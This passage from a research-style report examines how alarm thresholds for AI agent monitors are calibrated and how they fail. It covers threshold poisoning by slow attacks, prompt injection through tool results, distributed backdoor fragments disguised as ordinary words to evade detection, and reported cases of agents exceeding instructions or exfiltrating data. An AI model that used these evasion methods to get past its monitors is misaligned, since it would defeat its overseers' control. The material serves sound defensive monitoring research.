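Treating every run without an alarm as trusted raises the false-alarm rate over time. If a sliding window leaves out the highest 1% of normal scores because they raised alarms, the 99th percentile of the remaining scores is lower. A threshold set there falls too, so the next window leaves out more normal scores. After the window has refilled k times, the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99^(k+1), which is about 10% after ten refills. An attack that stays below the threshold still enters the window.

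An automatic check on the data helps, but some attacks still get past it. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) tests one on anomaly detectors for water plants. The check rejects a batch of data if more than 1% of its rows violate physical rules, such as the balance of water flowing in and out. Attackers who had to obey these rules did less damage, but the detector still learned to accept their attack. A narrow set of rules missed one attack, and a broader set added afterwards caught 89% of that attack's rows.

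Limiting how fast the threshold can rise gives people more time to respond. If it can rise by at most 0.0001 per step, the attack in the 41-step example causes alarms for about 20,000 steps. A harmless change of the same size causes just as many alarms, and an attack that grows more slowly than the limit can still avoid raising one. The limit therefore works best when harmless drift is known to be slow, as with a gripper that wears down over months, and when the team recalibrates separately for model updates. For some online learning algorithms, *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) derives certificates of robustness against an attacker who observes every update, if the poisoned data come from a specified set.

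A team can limit how far the moving threshold drifts by comparing it with a fixed reference threshold. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the moving threshold can depart from the reference by at most 0.5 before a person has to approve further changes. The attack in the 41-step example reaches that limit after 11 steps and continues to raise alarms. A slower attack can still raise the threshold by as much as 0.5, which would reduce the per-step detection rate from 37% to 20% for an attack that adds 2 to the score. The drawback is that a person has to review every harmless drift larger than 0.5.

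Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of the calibration data alongside the rolling ones. The frozen copies can't replace the rolling ones, because thresholds set once raised too many false alarms in later weeks. A fixed reference set also helps prevent drift tests from losing evidence as drifted scores enter the comparison, according to *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) and *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026). *The Price of Self-Calibration* argues that a fixed reference treats every shift as an anomaly, which doesn't suit a team that must tolerate some shifts. A compromise is to require human approval only when the rolling calibration moves more than a set distance from the frozen one.

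Delaying updates gives the team time to find an attack and delete its scores before they affect the threshold. If nobody finds the attack, the threshold still adapts to it, only later. A delay is easy to add to a sliding window but dangerous in a tracker. If the tracker in the 41-step example responds to each exceedance 1,000 steps late, it still has about 1,000 exceedances left to process when the threshold rises above the attacked scores. Processing them brings the threshold's total rise to more than 50 units, and it then needs about 100,000 steps to come back down.

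Having people label a sample of runs addresses the underlying problem, because labels distinguish an attack from drift. Even good drift tests don't remove the need for labels. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that conformal test martingales generally can't separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. In one experiment, only a small fraction of these martingales detected a shift that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

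The sample that reviewers read has to include runs without alarms, because an attack that the threshold already accepts raises few alarms. With a 1% target, attacked runs can determine the threshold set from a sliding window only when they make up about 1% of the window. A random sample of 299 runs from such a window has a 95% chance of including at least one attacked run, which is enough if reviewers recognise every attack they read. If they recognised only 13.6% of attacks, the rate at which Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands, they would need to read about 2,200 runs for the same chance of finding one. They can avoid most of this reading by starting with the highest-scoring runs, as when checking calibration runs for attacks.

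## What has been measured on agents built on language models?

Developers of a Pong agent can simulate thousands of normal games that look much alike. Normal runs of a language-model agent take longer to collect and vary far more. Two runs that book the right flight may share hardly any tool calls, because the agent searched three websites in one and asked the user a question first in the other. This variety widens the distribution of normal scores, which raises any percentile threshold. It also means that a few dozen runs won't cover every normal way of doing a task.

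A step is also harder to define for these agents. Fernandez Arias and colleagues count a thought, an action and its result as one step. Claude Code's auto mode checks single actions, and some monitors score every token. A rule that requires three exceedances in a row therefore covers three tokens in one system and three tool calls in another. Runs in the distributed-backdoor data average 14 steps, so a 200-step window like AD3's would never fill.

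### What to count as one unit

One user request can lead to several attempts, each with many steps. If operators review alarms by request, the false-alarm rate per request is what matters. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calibrates by request because false alarms add up over attempts as well as steps.

Gao's main test uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the results that tools return. A small classifier reads the agent's internal activations just after such a result arrives and estimates the risk that the agent will carry out the attacker's instructions. Gao ran each case up to ten times and kept the highest score among the attempts in which the attack failed. (Even the "safe" attempts here contain an attack, so the false-alarm rates may differ from those on ordinary work.)

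To limit false alarms to 10%, the threshold was set at the fifth-highest of 100 such maxima. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit for at least 95% of calibration sets, and the average rate should be about 5%. On new user tasks, the detector raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and two other versions reached 20%. Gao calculates that the probability of 14 or more by chance alone is about 0.2%, so the new tasks must have differed from the calibration tasks.

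With a 5% budget, false alarms fell to at most two cases, but detections also fell to at most two of the 38 cases in which the attack succeeded at least once. One version detected none of the 38, although its AUC over single attempts was 0.922.

False-alarm rates also differed between kinds of task, which the overall rate does not show. At the 5% budget, a detector that read only the visible text raised two false alarms, both on tasks in the messaging program Slack. Its false-alarm rate was 14% on Slack tasks and 2.7% overall.

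In a second test, on web tasks, Gao had 2,237 scored steps in the test set, but they came from only a few dozen task templates. The calibration set had 23 templates with safe runs. That would be enough to keep the false-alarm rate to 5% on average, but Gao requires 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit, which takes 59 templates for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit. Gao therefore set no threshold. *ConfGuard* (2026), which monitors maintenance agents, has the same problem. Its 50 calibration engines are too few for its 1% target, so its monitor never raises an alarm.

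More calibration runs don't help if the score takes only a few values. *PrefixGuard* (2026) predicts task failures by assigning each partial run to one of a limited number of risk states. Of 48 trained versions with a 10% false-alarm budget, 25 raised no alarm on any test run. So many successful calibration runs had reached the highest-risk state that the threshold had to be set above it to stay within the budget. A rounding error in an earlier version of the analysis had hidden part of this problem by counting scores equal to the threshold as above it. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, where scores separated better, one setting caught 84% of failures with 8.8% false alarms, and another slightly exceeded the budget, at 11.2%.

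### The distributed-backdoor study

Fernandez Arias and colleagues collected 2,082 runs from five language models. In each run, a manager agent divided a task among three others, which either queried a database or called services for weather, news and geography. In 1,101 runs, no fragment of the attack's hidden program entered the run. At least one fragment entered the other 981, and the attack succeeded in 428 of these and failed in 553.

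They tested six families of detector. The rates in the first two rows below are calculated from the reported precision and recall, with failed attacks counted as safe.

| Detector | Fitted to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two general language models, asked whether the run is safe | nothing | detected 1% and 56% of successful attacks; flagged 5% and 64% of safe runs |
| AgentDoG, a language model trained to spot unsafe agent behaviour | other agents' runs | detected 93%; flagged 91% of safe runs |
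| Three anomaly detectors | clean runs only | AUC below 0.7, and at or below chance in a new tool environment |
| Classifiers using text statistics of the run so far | clean and attacked runs | detected over 99% at a 1% budget |
| Classifier using only the latest observation | clean and attacked runs | detected 94% to 100% at a 1% budget |
| A 4-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on the raw text | clean and attacked runs | AUC 0.990 |

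The anomaly detectors were the only detectors here trained without examples of attacks, and they were among the worst. Fernandez Arias and colleagues explain that these detectors averaged each statistic over the whole run, which diluted a signal present in only one or two steps. The detectors also had no way to learn which deviations mattered.

For the comparison at a 1% budget, the researchers divided the runs into five parts. They set each threshold on the uninjected runs in four parts and measured the false-alarm rate on the fifth. The measured rates were between 1.0% and 1.7%, so the thresholds roughly kept to the budget. At 1.7%, about 19 of the 1,101 runs raised an alarm, compared with the 11 expected at 1%, and much of that excess could be due to chance.

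The false-alarm budget didn't cover runs in which an injected attack failed. The main detector flagged 1.1% of uninjected runs but 27.6% of all safe runs, which implies that it flagged about 80% of the failed attacks. The pooled figure therefore greatly overstates how often the detector flags ordinary work.

That detector caught 99.5% of successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left in the run. In nearly every case, there was still time to abort before the hidden program was assembled. The alarms came early because the classifier was fitted to partial runs. An otherwise identical classifier fitted only to complete runs raised its alarms much later, as the next table shows for three fixed thresholds.

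| Threshold | Detection rate | Median step of first alarm | Median steps left | False alarms, uninjected runs | Alarms, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.1% | 8 | 5 | 0.4% | 30.7% |
| 0.75 | 94.9% | 9 | 4 | 0.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.9 | 86.0% | 11 | 3 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

Encrypted text is long and looks random, which makes this attack unusually easy to detect. The researchers therefore rewrote the fragments as ordinary English words and refitted the detectors, keeping the 1% budget.

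| Detector reads | Length of observations | Detected, encrypted fragments | Detected, fragments written as words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps so far | included | 99.3% | 65.2% |
| All steps so far | left out | 99.5% | 44.4% |
| Latest observation only | included | 100% | 77.8% |
| Latest observation only | left out | 93.7% | 30.4% |

Reading the whole run helped only when the detector couldn't use length. Otherwise, earlier steps added nothing to what a single observation provided. Disguising the attack also delayed detection. With the complete-run classifier, a threshold of 0.5 and no length information, the median first alarm came at step 12, and only 22% of attacked runs triggered an alarm before the last fragment arrived.

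### A threshold chosen with labelled attacks

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, monitor groups of cooperating agents with a detector called AcMAS. It works in three steps:

1. During normal runs, AcMAS records the language model's final-layer activations at the end of each response, scales them to the same length and averages them.
2. It scores each new response by its cosine distance from this average. The distance is small when the two point in nearly the same direction.
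3. The researchers try different thresholds on labelled normal and attacked responses and keep the one with the highest F1.

The average is computed from normal runs alone, 100 by default, so the score is an anomaly score in the strict sense. Choosing the threshold by F1 also requires attacked examples, in a realistic mix with normal ones, as with AD3. Xu and colleagues describe maximising F1 as equivalent to maximising the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, but F1 depends on that mix, unlike the difference between the two rates.

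Calibrating the threshold on normal runs alone requires no knowledge of the attack except whether it raises or lowers the score. It also fixes the false-alarm rate in advance, whereas choosing the threshold with the highest F1 does not control that rate.

Across five attack scenarios, the detector detected 92% to 95% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 4% to 7%. The best thresholds were between 0.10 and 0.14, and the default of 0.12 worked nearly as well in all five scenarios. At 0.08, the false-alarm rate was 12%, and at 0.16, the detector missed 15% of attacks.

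If the 5% average applies to each response and errors are independent, one round with eight uncompromised agents has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. With 80 agents, the largest group tested, the chance is 98%. A team could instead set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate per response. Under the normal-score model, AcMAS would then still detect about 89% of attacks in the scenario with misleading text added to quiz questions, where its AUC was 0.994.

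Frequent false alarms do less harm with AcMAS than they would if each one stopped the run. After an alarm, AcMAS shifts the agent's activations towards the normal average and generates the response again, which adds about 12% to the computing time of that response. The shift is larger for higher anomaly scores, so a response just above the threshold hardly changes.

Switching to a new kind of task had a far larger effect than changing the threshold. Xu and colleagues computed the average from 100 runs on commonsense questions, applied it to two other kinds of task, and then gradually added normal runs from the new tasks.

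| New normal runs added | False-alarm rate, tool-use tasks | False-alarm rate, questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 83% |
| 100 | 100% | 19% |
| 150 | 70% | 8% |
| 200 | 16% | 7% |
| 300 | 7% | 6% |

At first, every normal response was further from the old average than the threshold allowed. Recovery was slow because the old runs stayed in the average. According to the paper, restarting the average with 50 to 100 runs of the new kind would be enough. The five best thresholds therefore agree only when each kind of task has its own average.

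### New tasks, tools and models

New tasks that use familiar tools reduce detectors' performance less than new tools do. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic runs. Holding out whole tasks made no clear difference to the AUC. The researchers then hid the names of tools, as if the agent had received new ones, and kept each detector's threshold at the value that had caught 80% of the attacks in training.

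| Detector | AUC, all tools known | AUC, no tools known | False alarms, all known | False alarms, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Neural network reading the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| The same network, trained with a fifth of tool names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The network had a separate input for unknown tools, but no training run had used it, so its effect on the score was arbitrary. Hiding some tool names during training gave the network examples that used this input, and kept the false-alarm rate nearly constant. This precaution is easy to add to any detector that takes tool names as input.

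Avoiding untrained inputs doesn't solve the whole problem. Another detector had none, because it turned each step into a numerical summary of its text. When Abbasi and colleagues tested it on new domains, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three of them, and its detection rate fell to 35% and 62% in the other two. Resetting the logistic regression's threshold with 200 unlabelled runs from the new domain also helped only partly, lowering its false-alarm rate there from 50%–72% to 22%–31%.

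Fernandez Arias and colleagues found a similar contrast between new tasks and new tools. A classifier detected encrypted fragments well on 300 runs of new tasks, but it detected practically none when they moved it from the weather and news tools to the database, although its AUC was still 0.864. Recalibrating on normal database runs would make the threshold usable again, but under the normal-score model, an AUC of 0.864 means detecting only about 22% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

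Sometimes no threshold can remove the false alarms. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a neural network that raised 14 false alarms on unseen tasks in AgentDrift, 12 of them with an attack probability above 0.99. Six came from coding and six from web browsing, and none from 209 safe medical runs. Normal browsing often leads to unfamiliar websites, which looks like an attack that sends data elsewhere. A stricter threshold for web tasks would therefore do little to reduce false alarms.

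A team can also change the language model that does the monitoring. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt with which a language model checks at each step whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The monitor flags a run if it flags any step.

| Monitoring model | Normal AgentDojo runs flagged | Hijacked AgentDojo runs flagged | Safe AgentDrift runs flagged | Attacked AgentDrift runs flagged |
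|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.3% | 90.0% | 22.1% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.8% | 88.3% | 31.3% | 87.4% |

Switching the monitoring model to Claude, with the same prompt and rule, cut false alarms by more than three quarters on one benchmark and raised them by about two fifths on the other. The false-alarm rate measured with one monitoring model therefore does not predict the rate with another, even on the same tasks.

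AlignmentCheck needed no training, and its ranking remained accurate on AgentDojo, with an AUC of at least 0.930. The detectors trained on AgentDrift all had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52 there. Abbasi and colleagues caution that AlignmentCheck's developers had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

These studies differ in which changes they cover:

| Study | Unseen attacks | Unseen tasks | New tools or domain | Changed agent model |
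|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez Arias and colleagues | no; refitted for the disguised version | yes, small loss | yes, threshold failed in one direction | no; all five models were in the training data |
| Xu and colleagues | partly; one default threshold served five scenarios | not separately | yes, 100% false alarms at first | no; each model gets its own calibration |
| Gao | no; one attack | yes, 10% budget exceeded | no | no |
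| Abbasi and colleagues | only together with a new benchmark | yes, little loss of ranking | yes, most thresholds failed | not separately |

### Alarm rates that developers have published

OpenAI disclosed that a monitor of its own coding agents covered tens of millions of internal runs in five months, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. About 1,000 runs raised a moderate-severity alert, and none outside deliberate tests reached the highest level. That is at most about one moderate-severity alert per 10,000 runs, or roughly seven a day, which a small team can review.

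The false-alarm rate at that level must be lower still, because many of the alerts came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. The detection rate is much less certain. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every incident employees reported on their own, but the coverage doesn't include the number of incidents. Even if the monitor had flagged 20 out of 20, its true detection rate could still be 86%, and employees may have noticed mostly the obvious cases. According to LLMBase, the monitor reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes after it ended, so its alarms came too late to stop the run.

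Anthropic's figures for auto mode are rates per action, not per run. Besides the 52 real cases described earlier, Anthropic tested 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the system. gu-log (2026) reports that the first stage missed 1.8% of them and both stages together missed 5.7%, compared with 17% of the real cases. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because the agents in the real cases were mostly exceeding their instructions rather than stealing data. But a team that tests only with staged attacks could easily overestimate its detection rate.

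False-alarm rates depend just as much on the tasks. In the stress test with ambiguous tasks that BestHub describes, auto mode's classifier blocked 32% of the authorised actions that reached it, about 80 times the 0.4% that Anthropic measured on ordinary traffic. Another language model supplied most of the test's labels. The requests were to delete branches, cancel jobs and restart services. An agent that mainly does such work could have a false-alarm rate far above 0.4%, so its operators need to measure the rate on their own tasks.
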